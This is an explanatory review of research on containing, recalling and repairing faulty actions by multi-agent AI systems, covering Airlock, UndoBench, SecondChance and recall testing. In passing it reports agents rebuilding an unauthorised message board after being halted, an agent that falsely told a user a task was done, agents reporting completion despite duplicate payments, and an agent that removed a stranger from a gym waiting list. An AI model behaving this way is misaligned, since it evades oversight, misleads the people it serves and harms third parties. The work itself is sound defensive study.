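Undoing an agent's change doesn't stop other agents that have already read the result and are acting on it. Airlock, a research system for groups of agents, finds those agents and blocks the actions that the faulty output has influenced, while other work continues. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a three-agent smart-home service.

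A planner issues a schedule for the devices once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and, for about 30% of requests, operates a desk lamp. An automation agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. In the test, the schedule contains a wrong entry. The assistant follows it, so its lamp commands are wrong even though the assistant is working properly and has permission to use the lamp. Its conversations share a memory, so the bad entry carries over into later requests.

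Withdrawing the planner's authority at this point would achieve nothing, because the planner has finished and the assistant is acting on its own valid permission. In the main test, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, in the median run, 15 of the 81 tasks were affected and seven wrong lamp commands had gone through. Another 13 could still be prevented, and the first was due 7.6 seconds later.

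Across their tests, Zhan and colleagues found that agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when the alert came. The other 75 would come from work that had not yet run, so emptying a queue at that moment would not have prevented them. The system had to predict which agents would produce them.

The problem can grow with the number of agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted models of how a single false claim spreads through a group of cooperating agents. In those models, the claim eventually spread to 82% to 100% of the agents, depending on which agents passed messages to which.

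### Following the output forward

Airlock needs a record of which agent read what. Each machine runs a program that carries the agents' messages, shared files and device commands, and logs each one. The agents don't hold the device credentials, so they can't operate a registered device without this program. A central coordinator combines the logs into a graph, with an arrow from each output to the work that used it.

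When an alert names a faulty output, Airlock follows the arrows forward. A piece of work v is affected if it is the faulty output itself, or if it used some affected u and

t_affected(u) ≤ t_use(u, v)

Here t_affected(u) is the time when u became affected, and t_use(u, v) is the time when v used u. Reading something from an agent before that agent became affected does no harm.

Suppose the online shop splits its work among four agents, and the list agent publishes the wrong customer list at 10:00.

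| Agent | What it used | Time of use | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List agent | Nothing; it produced the faulty list | – | Yes, from 10:00 |
| Refund agent | The list | 10:05 | Yes, from 10:05 |
| Report agent | The refund agent's totals | 10:03 | No |
| Email agent | The refund agent's totals | 10:08 | Yes, from 10:08 |

The email agent is affected even though it never opened the list. The report agent is unaffected because it read the totals two minutes before the refund agent read the list. A search that ignored the times would have stopped the report agent too. If the report agent reads the totals again at 10:10, it becomes affected.

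The graph shows what an agent received, but not whether that input affected its work. Unless an agent's software declares which inputs it used, Airlock assumes the agent used everything it received. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, three notes based on an outdated version led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board. Airlock also marked agents that read a faulty document to correct it. Cordon's lineage check has the same weakness, but a false alarm in Airlock can stop several agents.

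### Full quarantine and the selective cut

Airlock can respond in two ways. Full quarantine, the default, pauses all affected work, withdraws that work's permission to act on the outside world, and holds its outputs and pending actions. In the smart home, this silences the assistant and leaves the automation agent running.

The selective cut requires the operator to say beforehand which effects need protection. Zhan and colleagues protected the lamp commands but not the replies to users. Airlock then maps every route by which affected work could reach a protected effect, and chooses the set of holds that has

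the lowest total cost, with no route left from affected work to a protected effect

Holds are compared by an estimate of how much healthy work each would stop. Pausing the assistant and withdrawing its lamp permission would both break every route to the lamp, but withdrawing the permission stops less work because the assistant can still answer questions. In the shop, the cut might withdraw the refund agent's permission to pay but let it keep looking up orders.

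These estimates of lost work are rough and correlated only weakly (0.13) with the actual losses. A bad estimate can lead to stopping more healthy work than necessary, but it can't justify leaving a route open. The operator's choice of protected effects matters more. A user who believes a wrong reply may act on it, so a reply is harmless only if nothing important depends on it.

### A hold has to arrive first

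A hold that reaches the lamp's machine after the lamp command has stopped nothing. Airlock therefore counts a hold towards the cut only if

time now + planning allowance + control delay < earliest time of the action

Airlock allows 0.05 seconds for planning and normally assumes a control delay of 0.4 seconds. It therefore counts on a hold to stop a command due in 7.6 seconds, but not one due in 0.3 seconds. If the holds expected to arrive in time would leave a protected effect exposed, Airlock also sends temporary holds for everything that could leave the affected work, since some may still arrive in time.

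The assumed delay can be far too short. At the busiest site in the main tests, 1% of control commands took about 2.3 seconds or longer. If a wrong command were due in two seconds, Airlock would rely on a hold to stop it, but the hold might arrive 0.3 seconds too late.

For the selective cut, Airlock therefore counts a hold as working only after the site has confirmed it and the site's log has reached the coordinator, as in Zhu and Wang's protocol for retiring an authority. Once the confirmed holds block every route, Airlock declares the fault contained and releases the temporary holds it no longer needs. In the main tests this took a median of 0.18 seconds. The guarantee starts with that declaration and doesn't cover a command that gets through earlier.

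There is little evidence yet that checking deadlines improves the result. When Zhan and colleagues added a four-second control delay, a version that ignored deadlines let a wrong effect through in one of 12 runs, and the normal version let none through.

### Wrong commands stopped and healthy work kept

The smart-home results for the late alert are averages over five runs.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Replies affected by the bad schedule | Automation commands kept |
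|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Selective cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Blocking the planner's output made no difference, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Full quarantine did exactly as well as stopping the planner's team, which in this service included the assistant but not the automation agent. The assistant continued to reply under the selective cut, but none of its replies counted as correct.

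When the alert came early, before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response worked best. Blocking the planner's output stopped every wrong command and kept all 45 replies correct. Both versions of Airlock also stopped every wrong command, but they averaged only nine correct replies because they blocked the assistant's first read in just one run out of five. An operator of a service this small could reasonably do without Airlock.

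The case for it is stronger when faults cross team boundaries. Zhan and colleagues also ran workflows with seven agents at three sites, using scripted workers so that each response faced the same faults.

| Response | Runs with no wrong effect after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
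| Block every protected action | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Selective cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

"Healthy work" here means unaffected tasks that a response might have disrupted, and it excludes work that agents had to redo. In a separate comparison, cancelling the faulty agent's tasks through A2A was enough in only 12 of 42 runs. Returning to a LangGraph checkpoint stopped the wrong effects, but it kept only 16% of the healthy work without redoing it and repeated 25 outside actions. ACRFence was designed to prevent such repeats.

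The selective cut's advantage over full quarantine in the table may be due to chance. Over 48 matched runs, the cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more healthy work, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 10.6. A simpler version of Airlock, which holds affected outputs and actions but pauses no agents, also stopped every wrong effect and kept a median of 94% of healthy work. It needed seven control messages per run, compared with about 27 for the cut. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which agents read which outputs, rather than from finding the optimal set of holds.

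In ten runs where the fault spread aggressively, with affected agents continuing to take undeclared actions and start new tasks, the cut preserved all the healthy work, while full quarantine preserved 54%.

The selective cut also did better than full quarantine in a test with language models and real lamps, in which agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. Zhan and colleagues corrupted one booking, and all the models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, accepted it. After the alert, neither version of Airlock let a wrong lamp command or room announcement through. But full quarantine also blocks an affected agent's correct output, and that output may be mostly correct. Users asked six questions, only one of which concerned the room with the bad booking. When the planner had read that booking, full quarantine left all six unanswered, while the selective cut let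 the assistant answer five correctly.

### Where the alert comes from

In all these comparisons, Airlock received an alert that correctly named the faulty output. Airlock can detect by itself when an agent exceeds its permissions or time limit, but an agent can produce a wrong schedule without exceeding either, so someone or something else has to notice the error.

That may not happen. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. Something flagged a problem in only 31%, and no response removed the faulty information. The sample leaves out runs in which a check caught the mistake in time, but the failed runs are the ones in which an operator would need Airlock.

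The source of a failure may be unclear even after the failure itself is obvious. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods for finding the source in 1,228 failed runs. The best method correctly identified the responsible agent in 66.8% of runs and the exact step in 57.6%, averaged over five test sets. Three of those sets contained errors that researchers had planted. On natural failures of a hand-built system, the same method found the right step only 31% of the time.

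Airlock traces forward from whatever the alert names, so naming the wrong source matters. In 36 runs, Zhan and colleagues reported only a symptom further downstream and let Airlock search backwards for the cause. Every time, it ranked the symptom first and the true source second, and traced forward from the symptom. In nine runs where a bad plan had spread into several branches, this never stopped all the wrong effects. An operator who is unsure of the source could name several possible ones at once, but Airlock would then hold more healthy work.

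### Traffic that Airlock doesn't carry

Airlock can trace only what passes through its own programs. If the email agent copies the refund totals from a web page that Airlock doesn't monitor, the graph has no arrow and the emails go out. The logs also have to arrive promptly. In a stress test with 63 agents, the logs reached the coordinator tens of seconds late, and 21 of 22 runs had at least one wrong effect after the alert. Airlock never declared those faults contained, so the operator would at least have known that the recall was incomplete. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's practical limit at roughly ten agents on three machines.

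They also assume that agents make mistakes but don't try to evade the controls. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, halting the running experiments did not end the activity. Agents rebuilt an unauthorised message board after the evaluations resumed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### The schedule in the assistant's memory

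Airlock doesn't reverse the seven lamp commands that went through before the alert. It also leaves the bad schedule in the assistant's memory, which is why no response to the late alert produced a correct reply. Lifting the holds without repairing that memory would let the wrong commands start again.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose such a repair in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Once someone has identified the faulty memory, their method traces the claims, plans and later memories that depend on it. Unlike Airlock, it keeps a conclusion that also has support from an unaffected source. It then removes the faulty memory, sets aside later memories that repeat its errors, and reruns the steps needed for a new answer.

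The support check is lenient. It keeps a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget if one sound source supports it, even if that source covers only the destination. In 150 constructed cases, the method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative, which recomputed more. The alternative's broader repair seems the better choice for the smart home, because a schedule left in memory can switch the lamp again long after the operator has closed the incident.

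## Can agents repair their own mistakes? UndoBench and SecondChance

In the Airlock tests, an alert from outside the agent identified the faulty output. An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistakes would need less of this help, and several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from 2026 measure how well agents do so. Some present an agent with a correct action whose outcome it doesn't know, while others present it with a wrong action that was reported to it as successful.

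### The same task with and without a lost confirmation

The shop's ninetieth refund timed out, and nobody knew whether the customer had been paid. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 business workflows to study faults like this. In its main test, the service carries out the agent's action and then the connection drops, so the agent sees an error instead of a confirmation.

An agent that fails this test may simply be bad at the task. Sah and colleagues therefore ran each trial as a pair with the same starting state and random seed, once without the fault and once with it. Their main measure counts only the pairs in which the agent could do the task normally:

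conditional recovery = pairs that succeed both with and without the fault ÷ pairs that succeed without it

To succeed under the fault, the agent must reach the goal with every required effect happening exactly once. Charging a customer twice for one subscription counts as a failure even if the subscription is active.

The main study covered 12 workflows and 2,880 pairs. Agents succeeded without the fault in 2,406 pairs (83.5%). In 1,124 of those, they also succeeded with the fault, a conditional recovery rate of 46.7%. The simplest way of handling the error, repeating the call up to three times, caused duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials.

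### Keys that the service ignores

Sah and colleagues also attached an idempotency key to every request that changed something. Across all workflows, this raised conditional recovery only from 42.8% to 53.5%, but the results differed sharply between services.

| Workflow | What prevents a duplicate | Recovery, plain retry | Recovery, retry with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a subscription | The service recognises the key | 40% | 100% |
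| Sending money abroad | The service recognises the key | 65% | 100% |
| Switching traffic to a new version of a program | A repeat sets the same route again | 100% | 100% |
| Renewing a customer's service agreement | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Paging an engineer | Nothing | 0% | 0% |

Only three of the 12 services recognised keys, and agents recovered in every trial on those three. Three others produced no duplicates for reasons unrelated to the keys. The remaining six ignored the keys, and five of them produced a duplicate in every trial. A third method, which kept a journal of requests on the agent's side, did hardly better than plain retry (43.9%) because it could not query the service to find out what had happened.

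The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sah and colleagues later repeated it with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which completed 79.2% of trials without the fault. Their conditional recovery was 21.5% with plain retry and 33.2% with keys. After Sah and colleagues changed all 12 services to recognise keys, conditional recovery rose to 97.2% with no duplicates. The remaining 21 failures came from invalid or empty model responses.

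It is odd that newer models recovered less often than the small Llamas, but I would not read much into their ranking.

Most plain retries happen in the code around the model. In the main study, the fault added 0.86 tool calls to the average run but only 0.28 model calls, so the model often had no chance to check before the code tried again.

### Why the moment of failure matters

Sah and colleagues also varied when the fault occurred. The table shows conditional recovery for Gemini and GLM on four workflows, each with several changes. It includes results for a method that checks the service before repeating anything.

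| Response to the error | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then repeat if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a fault occurs before an action has any effect, repeating the action is safe and the recovery method makes no difference. A fault partway through is the hardest to repair. Checking worked in only one of the four workflows, where the agent could see that a new service already existed and continue from there. In another, Git had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt. In a third, the check could not detect a half-finished upload, so the software started it again. An agent therefore needs a permitted way to clean up after a fault, as well as a way to check what has already been done.

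In the main test, the action has always gone through when the error appears, so a program that never repeats anything would avoid every duplicate. This weakness helped the check-first method in seven of the 12 workflows, where it could not determine the outcome, did not repeat the action, and recovered every time. In real use, some of those requests would have been lost, and not repeating them would have left customers unpaid.

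### When checking is not enough

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) avoids this weakness by giving agents identical timeouts with different hidden outcomes. It tests nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on six simulated services. The models are instructed to carry out every action exactly once. The six strongest models handled an ordinary lost confirmation almost perfectly.

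| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate, six strongest models |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice, with no error | 74% |

After a timeout, these models usually checked whether the action had happened. This works if the action has already taken effect, but if the request is still on its way, the agent finds nothing and sends it again, and both requests take effect.

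Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes whenever a request is lost. To do so, it must resend the request within that time. If the request is instead delayed for twenty minutes, every check in the first ten gives the same result as if it were lost, so the agent resends it and causes a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

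In a test with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, software that assumed a maximum delay of one hour did everything exactly once in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every request, the success rate was 94% and the average run took a minute and a half. Across all the faults, letting every service accept keys cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Many of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, so the service couldn't recognize the request as a repeat.

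Agents did better with services that offered no way to look up an action than with services that did. The strongest models caused duplicates in 13% of runs without a lookup and around 30% of runs with one. They usually asked a human when they couldn't check, but when they could, they trusted an answer that was out of date. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an operator who relied on these reports would have missed most of the duplicates.

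### Restarting agents just after a real mistake

Unlike a lost confirmation, most wrong actions produce no error message. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected such mistakes from ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) working on simulated tasks. They saved the state of the simulation and the conversation just after each mistake, then had different models continue from there.

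The 129 saved states, or checkpoints, come from three existing benchmarks. τ²-bench (38 checkpoints) simulates customer service for a phone company and a bank, BFCL (37) has scripted requests that change data in various applications, and AppWorld (54) simulates personal apps, such as payment apps. A program flagged changes that departed from the reference solution, and an AI scan picked out doubtful cases for individual review. Only the program and the scan checked the other 102 checkpoints, so a few of the "mistakes" may be valid alternatives.

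Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each mistake could be fixed. For 57 mistakes, they found a sequence of permitted actions that worked when they ran it. For 15, they proved from the simulation's code that no fix existed. The remaining 57 are unknown because the researchers found neither a fix nor a proof that none existed.

The standard for a fix is strict. In one BFCL case, a user asked an agent to add a company to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for that, so it ordered a share and told the user the company was on the list. The order can be cancelled but not erased from the order book, so the mistake counts as impossible to fix. Most users would probably be content with a cancelled order, which is compensation rather than rollback.

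### Roaming on the wrong phone line

In one τ²-bench checkpoint, an agent has switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool returned a success message with no sign of a problem. To recover completely, the next agent has to reverse the change, finish the customer's request and tell the customer about the mistake.

Each model gets four attempts, with a different level of help each time. Unaided, it gets only the ordinary conversation. With a notice, it is also told that an earlier action was a mistake. With the location, it is told that the mistake was the call that switched on roaming. With a plan, it is also told what that call changed, how to undo it, and when to involve the customer.

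GPT-6.1 Sol fixed the mistake and reported it in 14 model calls when given the location, but needed 18 when given the plan because it asked the customer first. Other models made things worse in cases like this. In a quarter of its runs on the fixable τ²-bench mistakes, gpt-oss-20b left the mistake in place and made another change to the same line or record, such as switching on roaming again or buying data for the line.

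### Twelve recoveries out of 75

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best results of the 12 models in the main study. The percentages below count complete recoveries only.

| Help | GPT-6.1 Sol | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Notice | 15% | 2% |
| Location | 16% | 2% |
| Plan | 27% | 5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on only the 75 checkpoints from τ²-bench and BFCL, so its 16% is 12 recoveries and its 27% with a plan is 20. Fifteen of the 75 mistakes had no fix, so even a perfect agent would have reached only 80%. The 20 recoveries with a plan were all among the 37 mistakes with a known fix, a 54% recovery rate for that group.

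Telling most models that something was wrong, or even where, made almost no difference. They could read the faulty call in the conversation and still did not reverse it. A plan helped more, but 12 of the 57 mistakes with a known fix went uncorrected by every model in every condition.

Besides the ten open-weight models, Dokme and colleagues tested only GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6.1 Sol, the latter with low reasoning effort. They didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra or any Claude or Gemini model, so the results don't show how well the best current models recover.

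### A finished task can hide the damage

Most benchmarks would give an agent full marks for finishing the task. In AppWorld, agents passed the task's own test in 84 runs, but in 40 of these the original mistake remained, in some cases a duplicate payment. Only the open-weight models ran these tasks, but the problem lies in the scoring as much as in the models, because the test passed runs with unrepaired mistakes.

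An agent can also correct its mistake without completing the task. With a plan, Llama 3.3 70B corrected ten of the 38 τ²-bench mistakes but left the customer's request unmet in all ten. Dokme and colleagues therefore score correction and task success separately. In the phone line example, an agent might reverse the roaming change on the wrong line but never set up the right one, or set up the right line but leave the wrong one changed.

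Telling the customer is scored separately because, even after a perfect repair, the customer may have noticed the change or acted on it. Without a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer about the mistake in 74% of its runs on the fixable τ²-bench cases, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged 61% of these mistakes but corrected none. False claims also rule out a complete recovery, and the Replit agent's statement that its user's data could not be recovered would have counted as one.

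The rules let an agent make the correction without asking first, since this only restores the customer's own settings. In repeated runs on the fixable τ²-bench mistakes, GPT-6.1 Sol made 32 complete recoveries out of 54 when it knew the location of the mistake, but only two would have counted if the rules had required the customer's agreement first. When it had a plan that told it to ask, 43 of its 44 complete recoveries would have counted. Telling the customer afterwards seems enough for a phone setting, but the stricter rule is better for payments because a wrong correction can take money from someone.

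Agents later undid some repairs. In 13 of the 84 BFCL runs where an agent with a plan corrected the mistake, the agent later undid the correction. Even when the test software made the repair, agents undid it in 20 of 180 runs. A check right after the repair would have missed these cases, so there should be a second check at the end of the task.

Dokme and colleagues also traced whether and when repair became impossible in 30 BFCL runs. It was impossible from the moment of the mistake in nine runs, still possible at the end in 14, and unclear in the other seven. They found no run in which repair demonstrably became impossible later, as it does with a bank transfer or a hotel booking. Reacting faster would therefore have helped little in these simulations. That is unlikely to hold for services with deadlines.

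### Noticing a mistake and still not repairing it

Because GPT-6.1 Sol took over from other models, its results don't show how well it repairs its own mistakes. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on their own failures in long desktop tasks. Each agent resumed up to 25 steps after the decisive mistake, without a warning. Half of these mistakes became visible only 17 or more steps after the agent made them, often after it had declared the task finished.

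No agent noticed more than 44% of its mistakes at any of the points where it resumed. GPT-5.5 did best at finishing the tasks, completing 25.5% of them in at least one of three tries. It finished 85% of the simpler tasks from which Hu and colleagues built theirs, but the comparison is unfair because the recovery test uses longer tasks and only those that the agent had already failed. UndoBench's paired runs avoid this problem.

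Recognising the mistake helped surprisingly little. On average, agents finished the task in 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised it and 12.2% of those in which they didn't. They often named the problem but left the wrong data in place, or repaired one file but missed the others that depended on it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) similarly reports that agents that recovered fully from an error completed more of their tasks, while those that recovered partly did about as well as those that didn't recover at all.

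### Which repair would people choose?

Some mistakes have several reasonable repairs. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people which repairs they preferred. They used 20 participants' explanations to draw up eight criteria, including speed, thoroughness, side effects, communication and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people then compared 1,130 pairs of repair plans and tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough or long-term ones.

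People also disagreed a lot. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values. It could equally come from hurried answers about unfamiliar situations, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

BackBench, a set of 50 scenarios on simulated Linux desktops, tests whether these preferences improve an agent's repairs. In one scenario, the agent has posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee data in a company's public Slack channel instead of the accounting team's private one. To repair this well, the agent should delete the message, check who still has access to the file, post it in the right channel and explain what happened.

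The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with the information that harm has occurred. In the plain version, it begins the repair immediately. In the other two, it first writes ten plans and a second model picks one. The second model follows the eight written criteria in one version and is a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons in the other. Human judges compared complete repairs and preferred the version with the trained model to the plain agent 67% of the time, a lead of 120 points on a scale like chess ratings. They preferred the version with written criteria to the plain agent 61% of the time, a lead of 75 points.

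These numbers measure which repair people preferred, not how often repairs worked, so an agent could win a comparison by failing less badly. The experiment also didn't test an agent that follows a randomly chosen plan, so some of the gain may come from planning ahead rather than from people's preferences. Choosing among plans still looks worthwhile, especially when the agent has few steps, since the advantage was clearest with a limit of 15.

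### What simulations and single runs can show

SecondChance's main study runs each combination of model, checkpoint and level of help only once. A single successful run changes GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 1.3 percentage points, so the difference between 15% with a notice and 16% without one is too small to be meaningful. The larger gain from a plan appeared again when Dokme and colleagues ran the fixable τ²-bench and BFCL cases three times each. But all 18 fixable τ²-bench cases come from 14 phone-company tasks, and repeating them doesn't test a wider variety of tasks. UndoBench has the same limit, with thousands of runs on just 12 workflows. Its estimate of the overall benefit of keys ranges from zero to 24 percentage points.

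Dokme and colleagues chose their mistakes to cover different kinds of error and sizes of model, so the 16% is not an estimate of the share of mistakes an agent would repair in ordinary work. Simulations also leave out much of what makes repair hard, such as a customer spending a mistaken refund or traveling to a car-rental desk while the agent looks for the fault. But a company can give its agents undo tools that these simulations lack, so it would have to measure recovery in its own system.

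The tests are better at showing what goes wrong than how often it does. A single AppWorld run that passes with a duplicate payment uncorrected is enough to prove that completing a task doesn't mean the agent has repaired its mistakes.

### Would better models be enough?

There is good evidence that better models repair more mistakes. Dokme and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the 18 fixable τ²-bench mistakes, with three runs each.

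| Out of 54 runs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task, unaided | 36 | 50 |
| Corrected the mistake, unaided | 0 | 27 |
| Recovered completely, unaided | 0 | 20 |
| Recovered completely, with a plan | 21 | 44 |

GPT-5.5 was fairly good at the tasks but never repaired a mistake without help. The newer model repaired mistakes without help in half of its runs, so the gap between doing the tasks and repairing mistakes may shrink quickly.

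Training on repairs also helps. Hu and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 8,577 examples in which an agent makes a mistake, carries on, and later recovers. The share of mistakes the model detected rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, compared with 23.6% after training on a similar amount of faultless work. It also improved at ordinary tasks. But complete recoveries stayed rare, at no more than 4.7% on the original model's failures.

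While a request is still on its way, a search returns nothing however capable the model is, and better judgement can't supply the missing information. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%, but an agent that avoids a duplicate by not resending the request may leave the task unfinished. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets no error, and only a key on the original request can prevent the second effect.

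Services therefore have to accept keys on every action that changes something, whichever model the agent uses. Ordinary code should supply the key and keep it for retries, as it should after a checkpoint restore. In Li's tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that kept the original key caused a duplicate. However, a key prevents only duplicate actions, so it would not have stopped the shop's agent from refunding every customer on the February list once.

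## Testing recall in a running deployment

A company can order test recalls in a copy of its own system to find out whether its mail queue, payment provider and subagents will stop when an operator asks them to. Benchmarks can't show this for a particular company's system. Engineers already do something similar when they test backups or deliberately cause faults.

Administrators test a backup by restoring it on a separate machine, checking that the application runs, and timing the process. Otherwise they may learn only after an accident that the backup is incomplete or, as at PocketOS, stored in the volume it was meant to protect. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that rollback for agents be a tested procedure that also covers tool versions, settings and the format of the agent's memory. Restoring last month's prompt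 won't help much if the tools it refers to have changed.

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. The best-known form is chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to Netflix's "Simian Army", a set of tools that caused failures in the company's live systems. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes a cycle in which engineers state what they expect, inject a fault while monitoring the system, and reconfigure it if necessary. When testing recall, they might expect that no refund will reach the payment company more than five seconds after the operator presses stop.

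### Running one test

The online shop could copy its customer list, spreadsheet and invoices, replace every customer's email address in the copies with an address it controls, and open a test account with the payment company. The agent should keep its usual model, tools, framework and permissions, because changing any of them could change the result. The test has six steps.

1. Save the starting state and run the task several times without a recall, to see what normally happens.
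2. Restore the starting state and start the task again, while a script plays a colleague who edits some of the same files and runs unrelated jobs.
3. At a moment drawn at random beforehand, order the recall with the same button or command an operator would use.
4. Record what the screen and the agent report, and when.
5. Keep watching until every action the agent scheduled is past its due time. If a refund is queued for six o'clock, the test has to run past six.
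6. Compare the agent's report with the records of the mail server, the file storage, the cloud provider and the payment company.

The last step matters most because agents often report success after something has gone wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and other countries' cyber agencies, recommends checking agents' reports against system logs and denying agents write access to those logs.

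Even a service's record may show only that an undo command ran. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for judging an undo by its consequences, because cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that the call has already copied. The tester should therefore open the test mailboxes and check the account balance.

There is some software for collecting the evidence. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, and records matching traces of runs with and without the fault. Its users still have to compare the traces themselves.

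### What to count

| Measure | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Recalled | Effects stopped in time or exactly restored |
| Only compensated | Effects that stand, but with a correction or repayment |
| Still unknown | Effects whose outcome no record settles |
| Late effects | Effects that happen after the screen reports that the run has stopped |
| Time to the last effect | The time from the recall order to the last effect in any service's records |
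| Duplicates | Actions that took effect more than once, including repairs |
| Other people's work lost | Changes by others that the agent or the recall destroyed |
| Healthy work interrupted | Unrelated jobs that finish normally without a recall but not with one |

The first three are shares of all the effects the agent had dispatched, including those still held. The total should also include any effects that a surviving subagent dispatches after the order, because otherwise the worst failures would not be counted.

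A recall can fail people who never used the agent. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A test that checked only the user's own bookings would have missed the other customer's lost place.

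### An example with 60 effects

Suppose the shop orders a recall when its agent has dispatched 60 effects. The numbers are invented.

| Effects | Outcome in the services' records | Recalled | Compensated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 held emails | All cancelled | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 file edits | 19 restored, one in conflict with a colleague's later work | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 cloud jobs | 5 stopped before changing anything, one finished late | 5 | 0 | 1 |
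| 10 delivered emails | Corrections sent | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 subagent calls | Unknown | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total: 60** | | **44 (73%)** | **10 (17%)** | **6 (10%)** |

From its records, the shop can conclude only that it recalled between 73% and 80% of the effects. If it counted the four unknown calls as successes, it would report 48 effects recalled, or 80%. If it also counted the corrections, it would report 58, or 97%, although ten people had read a wrong email and nobody knew what the subagent had done. Leaving the unknown calls out of the total is no better, since 44 out of 56 is 79%.

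Counting unknowns as successes also rewards bad record-keeping. If the cloud provider's log had failed during the test, all six jobs would have become unknown, including the one that finished late, and the reported share would have risen from 80% to 82%.

The 73% depends on the mix of actions. If the run had included 40 more held emails and all were cancelled, the share would be 84%, but the shop would be no better at stopping a subagent. The four unknown calls might also be the only payments in the run. A company should therefore publish results for each kind of action, along with the amount of money at stake.

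The other measures detect a shortcut in the file edits. If the software had overwritten the conflicting file with its saved copy, the shop would have recalled 45 effects (75%) but destroyed the colleague's work. The late job counts as one late effect, but there could be as many as five, depending on when the four subagent calls took effect. If the job finished 11 minutes after the order, the time to the last effect is at least 11 minutes. Under the protocol for retiring an authority, the verdict would be "indeterminate" if nothing else was known to be open.

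### Choosing the moment, the subagents and the fault

Testing at random moments fairly represents ordinary recalls but rarely hits a short window. If a task lasts 20 minutes and spends two seconds waiting for a payment provider's reply, a random stop will fall in those two seconds about once in 600 tests. The company should add tests that trigger the recall at such points, such as just after a request goes out and before the reply arrives. It should also order some recalls an hour after the task has finished, since people often notice a mistake only then.

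The tester can repeat the task with one, four and 16 subagents to see whether adding subagents increases late effects and the time to the last effect. The credentials issued during the run and the services' logs give a more reliable count of subagents than the agent's own list, because ASD warns that agents may start subagents the operator can't see.

To test the loss of a service, the tester can block a request before it reaches a payment company, or let the request through and block the reply. The agent sees the same failure in both cases. The tester can also cut the connection that carries revocations, to check whether the operator's screen shows "stopped" while a gateway still lets calls through.

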